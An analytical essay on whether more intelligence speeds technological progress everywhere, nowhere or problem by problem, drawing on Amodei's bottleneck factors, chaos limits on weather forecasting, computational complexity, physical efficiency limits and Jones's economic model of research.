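# Is Technological Progress Bottlenecked Everywhere, Nowhere, or Problem by Problem?

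## The question and the three answers

Returns to intelligence are how much faster or further work on a problem advances with better or more reasoning. Forecasts about artificial intelligence depend heavily on these returns, and forecasters often assume they are the same for all technology: either enough intelligence solves nearly everything quickly, or experiments, materials and institutions hold everything back. Two problems, one from algebra and one from medicine, suggest that the returns are unlikely to be the same everywhere.

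The Jacobian Conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space around a given point. Mathematicians conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number at every point, some other polynomial map undoes the original exactly. The economics writer Noah Smith reports, in an essay that Asia Times republished in July 2026, that an AI model disproved the conjecture after it had stood open for 87 years. The search for a counterexample and the check can both be done on a computer, so nobody had to wait for an experiment. To check a proposed counterexample, a person can multiply out the determinant to confirm that it is the same non-zero number everywhere, then confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which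 means that nothing can undo the map.

Even a brilliant chemist would have to wait decades to see whether a drug that slows human ageing helps patients live to 110. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guesses in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and he includes a doubled human lifespan among the results. But he concedes in a footnote that people might achieve the doubling within that window and not know it.

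### Two universal claims and a mixture

We need one more term to state the possible answers exactly. The speed-up on a problem is the rate of progress with added intelligence divided by the rate without it.

- Bounded everywhere: on every problem the speed-up levels off at some modest figure, however much intelligence anyone adds, because something else is in short supply.
- Bounded nowhere: on no problem does it level off for long, because enough intelligence gets past whatever stands in the way.
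- Bounded problem by problem: it levels off early on some problems, late or never on others, and only a look at the problem tells which.

"Everywhere" and "nowhere" are universal claims, so one clear counterexample refutes either of them. The Jacobian result, if it stands as Smith reports it, counts against "everywhere" because the missing input was reasoning, and more reasoning supplied it. Faster-than-light travel counts against "nowhere", at least if known physics is right. If both counterexamples hold, the answer is "problem by problem".

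The problem-by-problem answer is easy to defend because it would be true whether AI transformed one problem in a hundred or ninety-nine. To be informative, it must specify what share of problems would speed up, by at least how much, for how much added intelligence, and over how many years. The size of the speed-up matters as much as the share of problems. Amodei's forecast for biology also has a limit. He thinks a tenfold speed-up is likely, is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one. A limit of tenfold or a hundredfold would still transform medicine, while a limit of 1.2 times would hardly be noticeable.

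### What "bounded" can mean

Some of the quarrel comes from the word itself, which covers a ceiling, a slow rate and a high cost.

A ceiling is a level of performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed. Light speed is one, and so is the minimum energy that a computer must use to erase a bit. Ceilings often matter little, because what counts in practice is the headroom, the distance between today's best performance and the ceiling. For example, a mathematical conjecture has an absolute ceiling, since there is nothing left to do once someone settles it, but knowing this doesn't help predict how fast anyone will get there.

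When a process is slow, the goal is still reachable but takes a long time. Much of the delay is serial time, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. Extra workers cannot shorten it, just as they cannot make cells divide faster. High cost is a different kind of limit. Amodei's example of a field short of data is particle physics, where ingenious people have many theories but too few measurements to choose among them. They lack a larger particle accelerator, which no law of nature forbids but which would be expensive to build.

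A rough test is to ask what would remove the obstacle. Waiting can overcome a slow rate and money can overcome a high cost, but neither can overcome a ceiling. A project can have enough money and still face a slow rate. For example, a rich sponsor can run fifty ageing trials at once, but each will take as long as a single trial would. By this test, the ageing drug faces a slow rate, and it is unknown whether it also faces a ceiling. Amodei infers from turtles that live 200 years that humans are not at a theoretical limit, but the turtles show only that some animal bodies can last that long. A human body may need much more than a drug to do the same.

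### Domains, problems and routes

It also matters what the bound applies to. A domain is a field of technology, such as medicine. A problem is a stated goal within it, say ten more healthy years for people now aged sixty. A route is one way of reaching the goal. Giving people a pill and counting deaths is one route. Another is giving them the pill and reading a biomarker, a measurable sign in the body that stands in for ageing itself. Amodei guesses that reliable biomarkers may be the most important missing piece, because they would turn a wait of decades into something much shorter. (How far anyone can trust such substitutes for the long experiment is a matter of dispute.)

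A limit on one method need not put the goal out of reach. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, gives an example from rocketry. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how a rocket's speed depends on the speed of its exhaust. Solid fuels like gunpowder couldn't produce exhaust fast enough for space travel, but liquid hydrogen and oxygen could, and 41 years later a rocket reached space. Someone who had studied only gunpowder would have found a real limit and wrongly concluded that spaceflight was impossible.

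This makes it harder to show that a problem is closed than to show that it is open, which takes only one working route. Showing that it is closed requires ruling out every route, including those nobody has thought of, and usually only a physical law or a mathematical proof can do that.

Judging by domain misleads in the other direction, because it averages unlike problems. Medicine is slow on average, but that average is a poor guide to any particular medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline. By his earlier account, the mRNA vaccines against COVID took 9 months. The pandemic emergency explains some of that gap, but so does the size of the vaccines' effect, because a trial can detect a large benefit with fewer patients. Most new drugs barely work, so regulators need huge studies to tell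 whether they work at all.

### Two lists of bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the rate of progress, so that improving the other inputs adds little. Amodei takes the idea from economics and gives the example of an air force, which gains nothing from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Planes and pilots are complementary inputs, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. He asks which inputs are complementary to intelligence and names five. He does not sort them by ceiling, rate and cost, but they fit those categories fairly well, and the last column is an attempt to sort them that way.

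| Amodei's factor | How it limits progress | An example | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals, hardware and people move at their own pace, and experiments often build on one another | Animal studies that take months | Slow rate |
| Need for data | Reasoning cannot replace observations that nobody has made | Particle physics | High cost, slow rate |
| Intrinsic complexity | In chaotic systems small errors grow until prediction fails | Three bodies orbiting one another | High cost, close to a ceiling |
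| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out or delay some steps | Clinical trial rules, nuclear power | Slow rate, high cost |
| Physical laws | Some things are impossible | Travel faster than light | Ceiling |

Amodei treats this list as a description of the short run. He thinks that over time people can use intelligence to get around most of the factors except physical laws, such as by replacing an animal study with a cell culture, building a better instrument, or reforming the trial system. If he is right, the same problem can be bottlenecked over two years but not over twenty, so any claim about the proportion of problems that are bottlenecked needs to specify a time span.

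In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that can be done on a computer, and asks what would then run short. He names four scarcities. Selection means choosing which questions and proposals deserve further attention. Physical access means being able to test a proposal by experiment, measurement or observation. Validation means determining which claims the evidence supports, and how firmly. Institutional choice means deciding whether those claims justify acting or accepting a risk, and who is responsible for the decision.

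His imagined search for a material that survives an extreme environment illustrates them. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulation to cut them to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Someone must then link the measurements to calibration records and processing history before a composition can be called a success. A project leader may also have to choose between the most informative candidate and the most urgent one. Even if the first step became a thousand times more productive, the instrument schedule would still have room for only two samples.

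DeBardeleben raises an objection himself: selecting and validating are also reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. He replies that a model cannot have a measurement that nobody made, and that authority has to come from an institution. This reply is convincing for physical access and institutional choice but seems weaker for selection. Picking six compositions out of forty is mostly inference, and the rest depends on whose priorities count, which he already treats as institutional choice. Validation similarly combines analysis that AI can take over with measurements that it cannot. With very capable AI, then, the four scarcities might shrink to roughly two, physical access and institutional choice. A national laboratory has plenty of both, which is a reason to read the argument with some care but does not refute it.

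The two lists partly overlap. Amodei's speed of the outside world and need for data both fall under DeBardeleben's physical access, and Amodei's constraints from humans cover much of institutional choice. DeBardeleben has no separate category for physical laws or intrinsic complexity, because he is asking what slows a research programme, not what is ultimately attainable. He identifies where in the work a backlog forms, while Amodei explains why it might persist.

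### Who stands where

Almost nobody literally believes that technological progress is bottlenecked everywhere or nowhere. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, comes near "nowhere". In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to have "truly sci-fi technologies" a year or two into the process, including molecular nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft. Even this forecast keeps the spacecraft within the physical limit of light speed. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly yield vastly better AI, but doubts that anyone has shown that enough superb workers are all these sci-fi technologies need. It argues that unless AIs can do more or less anything, how long a technology takes to arrive depends on how hard it is to develop, which few people have tried to work out.

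Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would kill everyone, also expect few lasting limits. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that capabilities can run into "bottlenecks and plateaus" but deny that these would happen to fall near the human level. They point out that human intelligence has many limits too, yet it took humans to the moon and chimpanzees never got there. The comparison supports a large gap in overall power, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be on a given problem. The moon landing also needed factories and test flights, not only intelligence.

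The economist Ioana Marinescu and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording come close to answering "everywhere." They expect returns to intelligence to saturate because thinking and physical work are complementary inputs, but their view allows for large gains from AI before then. Amodei says that Tyler Cowen and Matthew Yglesias have raised the stronger worry that the real world already limits the pace of progress, though he doubts that they fully hold that view.

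The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence itself has a limit. In remarks that Smith quotes, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimum, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which at some point is round enough. Smith takes the idea seriously but still sees room for huge gains, partly because it is easier to build more thinking machines than to produce more people. Machines might also gather the unwritten tricks that skilled factories depend on, and find patterns too diffuse for a human mind to hold. None of this requires an AI much smarter than the smartest person, but Smith presents these gains as possibilities and gives no measurements.

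Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think that AI can far outperform people on "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks", chess among them. This is a claim about proportions, as is Cotra's if it is read as "nearly all". Amodei takes a position between them, describing a "messy admixture" that varies by task and field, and the economist Benjamin Jones also expects the answer to differ across fields. On this reading, most participants accept that some problems are bottlenecked and others are not, but they disagree about the mix, which none of them has measured.

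### Amodei's view in 2026

Amodei still broadly holds to the five factors he set out in 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the caveat that the physical world's response time may limit it. He still expects a century of progress in a decade, and he adds that many consequences may lag behind the technology by a few years.

By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he sees the regulatory system as the main brake on biomedicine and fears AI will "jam or overload" it with new candidates. He puts less emphasis than before on slow and expensive experiments, because AI simulation or analysis may soon do many of the steps in the clinical process, from predicting toxicity to supplying surrogate endpoints. These are early measurements that stand in for the final outcome, and he thinks they are especially important in ageing.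 The 2024 essay had already mentioned both better models and bureaucratic delay, so he is shifting emphasis within the same list, from the speed of the outside world to constraints from humans. He bases this shift on what he expects AI to do, and reports no trial that a simulation has replaced.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In 2024 he counted the same span from the arrival of powerful AI, so his forecast has, if anything, become slightly bolder. He also calls for slowing the improvement of AI models to give safety work time to catch up, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discusses principles for legislation. He has not concluded that more intelligence would bring little.

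## Limits set by physics, computation and unpredictability

Only a few limits on technology have been proved. They come from physics, the mathematics of chaos and, less securely, the theory of computation. How much such a limit matters depends on how much room for improvement remains below it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, gives two reasons why a task might leave little room to improve on human ability. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw. Or it may be so hard that even an unlimited intelligence would do it badly, like predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year. Comparing scores can't distinguish the two kinds of task, because brilliant performers do no better than competent ones at either.

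### How chaos limits prediction

The clearest examples of tasks that are too hard for anyone come from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster knows the present state of a system to within an error e₀, and the error grows at a rate λ per day. After t days the error is e₀ multiplied by e^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, a. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

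T = (1/λ) ln(a / e₀)

The range of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so even large improvements in measurement extend it only a little. If errors double every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty.

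The formula limits how far ahead anyone can predict only if the error can't shrink below some size. Otherwise, each halving of the error adds more days. Heninger (2023) gives an example of such a limit, a frictionless pinball table on which a ball bounces between three discs. With discs of 2 cm radius set 5 cm apart, an error in the ball's path grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom therefore reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to miss a disc entirely. A player who aims to within a millimetre loses track of the ball after two bounces, so ten million times more precision adds ten bounces. Aiming more finely than an atom's width doesn't help, because the ball's speed then becomes less certain under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

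### Does the weather have a two-week limit?

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. On the pinball table, every bounce multiplies the error by about the same factor, but in the atmosphere, errors grow faster at smaller scales. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes this using an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days, errors in its individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies within each cloud double faster still.

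Suppose a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model follow smaller features. If errors in those features double twice as fast, this adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings give only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. On this account, forecasts have a ceiling that no imperfect measurement can raise. But Palmer noted that nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, behave this way.

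Others have put the limit somewhat later. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite physics-based simulations in which errors level off at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Their own experiment seems to break the limit altogether. They used GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They ran a forecast for a date in 2020, compared it with the recorded weather, traced the error back to the starting conditions, adjusted those slightly and repeated the process many times.

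Across 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts kept useful skill to 27.5 days and detectable skill to 33. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in our knowledge of the atmosphere. They contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather record they had to reproduce, so it is unlikely that they simply wrote the answer into the input.

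The method requires data on the weather being forecast, so it can't be used to predict tomorrow's. It also covers only large-scale weather, because Vonich and Hakim used a version of GraphCast with a coarse grid. More seriously, the adjustments may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast as well as correcting errors in the starting conditions. The adjusted starting conditions improved four-day forecasts by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model.

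Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports this worry. Adjusting the model and leaving the starting conditions alone improved the forecasts by about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. If adjusting the model alone can keep a forecast accurate, a good long forecast doesn't show that better measurements of the atmosphere would have been enough.

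Such models may also be unable to test the two-week limit at all. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, find that AI weather models lack the explosive early growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar failing in four recent models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the cause to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They trained twelve networks of the same design on a toy atmosphere with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. The networks trained on the coarsest data predicted the large scales about seven times more accurately than those trained on complete data, and their errors grew about eight times more slowly.

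The same trade-off appears in real weather models. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2 days for the version that steps forward an hour at a time. Errors grow faster in the hourly version, at a rate closer to that of physics-based models.

So the long forecasts came from a model that lacks the process supposed to make them impossible. Vonich and Hakim instead infer that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, because their forecasts matched the real atmosphere rather than a simulated one. They could be right, but the follow-up makes this harder to infer from the 2020 forecasts. The two-week limit now looks less certain than Palmer's sum suggests, but nobody has yet used this method to successfully forecast weather more than two weeks before it happened.

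If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, though, intelligence can also lengthen the horizon through better choices of what to predict and what to average over. Those choices can reduce λ, and halving λ doubles the horizon, whereas better measurement reduces e₀, which lengthens the horizon only logarithmically. The real atmosphere's predictability limit still caps the gain from reducing λ.

### What stays predictable

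July in Paris will probably be warmer than January next year, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems stay predictable after the details become unpredictable. They add that the statistics can also become unpredictable if they shift chaotically themselves, or if the system can settle into several patterns depending on how it starts.

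Forecasters can still use the parts of the weather that remain predictable. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to ignore fine detail and predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather from two weeks to two months ahead. They report that it roughly equals the leading European physics-based forecast and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six. Getting the weather's statistics right still takes care. When Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year, some failed, for example by becoming unstable, drifting or losing the seasons.

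People can also control a system that they can't predict. Heninger concedes that professional pinball players score well by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table, but he claims that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy without prediction. Readers disputed this claim in the LessWrong discussion under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. One reader objects that good players can keep a ball in play for days, so the 12-bounce limit has almost no bearing on the score. In a long comment, a reader argues that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the hot plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but simple, very fast control systems hold it in place.

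The critics are right about pinball. Heninger's arithmetic is correct, but it limits forecasts of an untouched ball, and we can infer little from it about what a player can achieve. Control, however, requires an actuator (something that can push on the system) that is fast and strong enough. A fusion reactor has magnets, but nobody has anything comparable for a hurricane. The same comment suggests changing taxes and insurance decades in advance to discourage people from building on exposed coasts. That might well save more lives than a better forecast, but it depends on legislators and homeowners, so the limit would be what Amodei calls constraints from humans rather than prediction.

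In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala says that prediction has real limits, but that they need not lie close to human ability. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about bottlenecks in general.

### Problems that are hard to compute

Some problems are hard even when nothing about them is uncertain. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For problems in the class P, that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check, even when the puzzle is large and hard to complete. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their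 answers are easy to check. Nobody has proved this, so the limits set by computation are less certain than those set by physics.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With twenty cities, there are about 60 million billion possible routes. Better methods avoid trying them all, but the fastest method known to guarantee an exact answer still takes roughly twice as long for each city added. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only about ten more cities in the same time, a small gain like the one in weather forecasting.

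Some critics argue that AI can never be much more powerful than people because most important tasks are hard in this sense. As the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, which brings only slightly larger rewards and makes little difference in the long run. Branwen quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who points out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to simulate. Naam also supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then build a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70% as intelligent as itself.

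Gwern thinks that nearly every step in this argument is weak. The theorems mostly concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, while in practice people usually face ordinary cases and will accept a good answer. Researchers have found the exact shortest route for lists of up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor. Naam's calculation holds the amount of computing fixed, but a capable agent could acquire more. A small advantage on each task may also still decide a contest, as it does in chess.

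This defeats the general argument, since we can infer little about the cases people care about from how hard a problem's worst cases are. But Gwern's workarounds are not always available. For some problems, theorists have proved that finding even a rough approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. Cryptographers choose problems that they believe are hard in ordinary cases too, and an approximately correct key is useless. Gwern replies that spies seldom break the cipher, and instead steal the key or tamper with the computer before it reaches its owner. The mathematical limit therefore applies to only one of the ways to get the secret.

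### Headroom in four technologies

Physical limits allow a more exact comparison because engineers can measure how close they have come to each one. Four well-known limits show how much that distance varies.

- A heat engine turns heat into work. Sadi Carnot's limit is 1 minus the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, both measured from absolute zero. A modern gas turbine burns fuel at about 1,600°C. With the surrounding air as the cold side, that gives a limit of about 84%. The best power stations, which also use the turbine's exhaust to raise steam, reach about 64%.
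- A solar cell with one light-absorbing material wastes some sunlight whatever the material. Photons with too little energy pass through it, and photons with too much lose the surplus as heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser worked out the resulting limit, which is about 33.7% for the best choice of material. The record for such cells in unconcentrated sunlight is about 29%.
- An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that it survives noise. Claude Shannon proved that a channel of given bandwidth and noise has a maximum rate for reliable messages. By 2001 engineers had simulated a code that needed less than 1% more signal power than Shannon's minimum, although it worked on very long blocks of data and the shorter codes in everyday devices do less well.
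- A computer must spend a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit, as Rolf Landauer showed. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, assumes about ten erasures per arithmetic operation. That would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, while today's chips manage about 10¹³.

| Technology | Limit | Best so far | Possible improvement |
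|---|---|---|---|
| Heat engines | About 84% at today's turbine temperatures | About 64% | 1.3 times |
| Single-material solar cells | About 33.7% | About 29% | 1.2 times |
| Error-correcting codes | Shannon's minimum signal power | Within 1% of it | 1.01 times |
| Computing | About 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule | About 10¹³ | 3 million times |

An unlimited intelligence could hardly improve on the best codes, but it might make computers millions of times more efficient, so no single figure for headroom could describe both. However, the table covers only one measure of each technology. A solar panel close to its efficiency limit can still become cheaper, and a telephone company that can't improve its codes can lay more cable.

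Each limit also depends on assumptions that an engineer may be able to drop. Carnot's limit rises if the turbine can run hotter, which requires materials that survive the heat. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, which would avoid this, could in principle use less energy.

Solar cells are a practical example of this. The Shockley–Queisser limit applies to cells with one absorbing material, and a tandem cell uses two. The upper layer absorbs the more energetic light and lets the rest through to a lower layer suited to it, so less energy turns into heat. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 34.85% efficiency with a layer of perovskite, a cheap crystalline material, on top of silicon. That is more than any single-material cell can achieve in ordinary sunlight. Two ideal layers could reach roughly 45%, and an unlimited stack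 about 69%. The Shockley–Queisser limit is still correct for single-material cells, but it does not limit solar power as a whole. However, perovskite degrades faster than silicon, and it takes a long time outdoors to show that a panel lasts.

### The room left for AI itself

How much further AI can improve matters for every other problem, because it limits how much intelligence could be applied. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, measures this room for improvement in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. It gives its estimates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

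| Source of improvement | Room left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 orders of magnitude (range 9 to 15) | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | About 2 with current methods, about 6 in all | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | Available solar energy |

The software figure starts from a guess that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, a gap of five orders of magnitude if each operation is equally useful. Forethought then added four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The production figure comes from multiplying two possible increases. AI chips' share of the world's electricity, now perhaps 0.1 to 0.3%, might grow a hundredfold, and solar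 power on Earth might increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times.

The software, full chip-technology and Earth-based production figures add up to about 23 orders of magnitude, but some are much more reliable than others. Landauer's limit comes from physics, though its conversion to arithmetic operations is a rough guess. No theorem supports the software figure, which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction. Forethought sets human constraints aside and warns that progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit.

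Even if all 23 orders of magnitude of extra computing were available, the benefit would vary by problem. In the worst cases of the travelling salesman problem, the work doubles with each added city, so the extra computing would allow for about 76 more cities. In weather forecasting, it can't replace measurements that nobody has made. But it could transform a field where each tenfold increase in computing brings a large gain.

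We can't infer from these distances how fast anyone will cover them. Shannon published his limit in 1948, and engineers first came close to it in the 1990s, although no law of physics had stood in their way. Robert Gallager had described a suitable family of codes in the early 1960s, but the computers of the time were too weak to make much use of them, and most engineers forgot about them for thirty years. Past rates of technological improvement are better evidence of the likely pace.

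## Economic models of what more intelligence adds

When one step of a job becomes faster, the other steps take up more of the time that remains, so each further improvement to the fast step helps less. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose reasoning takes a third of the time spent on a problem, and building and testing take the rest. If AI makes the reasoning instantaneous, the job takes two thirds as long, so it runs 1.5 times as fast. Making the reasoning only ten times as fast achieves most of that gain, because the job then runs 1.43 times as fast. If reasoning takes 99% of the time instead, making it instantaneous makes the job run 100 times as fast.

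Amdahl's law leaves out how people would reallocate resources once one step became faster or cheaper. A laboratory that no longer had to pay for reasoning could spend the savings on more technicians. Economists' models include this choice, and they also allow a slow step to limit output more in some kinds of work than in others.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a long list of tasks, with people performing some and machines the rest. His machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much a weak task holds back the strong ones, which he represents with a parameter, θ.

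θ determines what kind of average to take. If n equally important tasks have outputs r₁ to rₙ, the rate of progress is proportional to

((r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n)^(1/θ)

In a simple example with two tasks, both start with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one to 100.

| θ | Kind of average | Result when one task rises to 100 | Limit as that task rises forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | None |
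| 0 | Geometric | 10 | None |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minus infinity | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero and mostly uses −1, which is close to an estimate across hundreds of fields. As further support, he points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This comparison overstates the gain from computers, because economists without them would have run smaller calculations. But he makes the same point about telescopes and microscopes, which are vastly better than the naked eye, and it is hard to think of a science that sped up in proportion to its instruments.

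About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour, and Jones uses this as the machines' share of the budget. If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already perform, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast.

This is more than Amdahl's 1.5 because the laboratory can move its budget. Making the machine tasks instantaneous still gives a factor of 1.5, but it also frees the third of the budget that went to those tasks. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on people instead of two thirds, which buys 1.5 times as much human work. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.25.

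For θ = −1, each of Jones's other limits equals 1 divided by the square of the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI has not transformed.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of today's spending left over | Limit if the budget stays put | Limit in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks (those AI can do) | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All of the machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
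| All machine tasks, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

So the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. A hundredfold improvement at the tasks machines already perform gives a speed-up of 2.04, and unlimited further improvement adds only another 0.21.

The limit of 225 applies only if every other research machine, including centrifuges and telescopes, also becomes infinitely productive. If AI transforms only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls to about 18 by the same arithmetic. Reaching the limit also requires infinitely capable machines. If machines start out doing half of all research tasks, then take over 90% of the tasks humans do and become ten times as productive, Jones's formula gives about 14.

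The same formula can therefore produce a small gain in one field and a huge gain in another. The gain would be limited to a factor of 2,500 if AI could transform all but 2% of a field's spending, but to a factor of 2.8 if 60% were beyond its reach. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all tasks are reasoning, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share. This fits the problem-by-problem view but doesn't prove it, because the share of spending that AI can't transform is an input to the formula, and nobody has measured it for most fields.

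The results are also sensitive to θ. For other negative values, the shortcut uses a power of 1 + 1/|θ| instead of the square. The 2.25 becomes 3.4 if θ is −0.5, and about 86 if θ is −0.1. Two people who agree about everything AI can do could therefore still disagree about whether to expect explosive progress or a modest improvement, only because they assume different values of θ.

All of these figures describe the speed-up at the moment AI improves. It would partly fade if earlier progress makes further progress harder, which Jones thinks is usually true of quantities that people expect to grow exponentially, such as productivity or the power of computer chips. But even a small speed-up would matter if it lasted. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, or 1.44 times as fast, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

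### Does intelligence saturate?

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector includes any work that someone has to do in person, so surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they require a lot of thinking.

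Their argument is that intelligence mainly reduces waste. A better controller in a car factory can raise output and produce less scrap, but the machines can move only so fast, and once they run at their limit there is no waste left to remove. In their formula, total output Y depends on physical output P and intelligence I:

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on the physical sector, and ρ plays the same role as Jones's θ. If ρ is negative, the term containing I shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, and output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P. Only more physical output can raise the total beyond that limit. Kording and Marinescu also allow for a separate kind of saturation, in which doubling an AI system's computing power less than doubles the intelligence it supplies.

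Some of their evidence is weak. They point out that cognitive ability declines slightly with earnings among the very highest earners, but this compares people within the human range, and earnings are a poor measure of what intelligence could do for a technical problem. Their evidence from information technology is better. Computing became far cheaper, yet it added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. But those computers could do only a narrow set of tasks. Jones's model also predicts a small gain from machines that do a few tasks extremely well, and a much larger gain if they can do a wider range.

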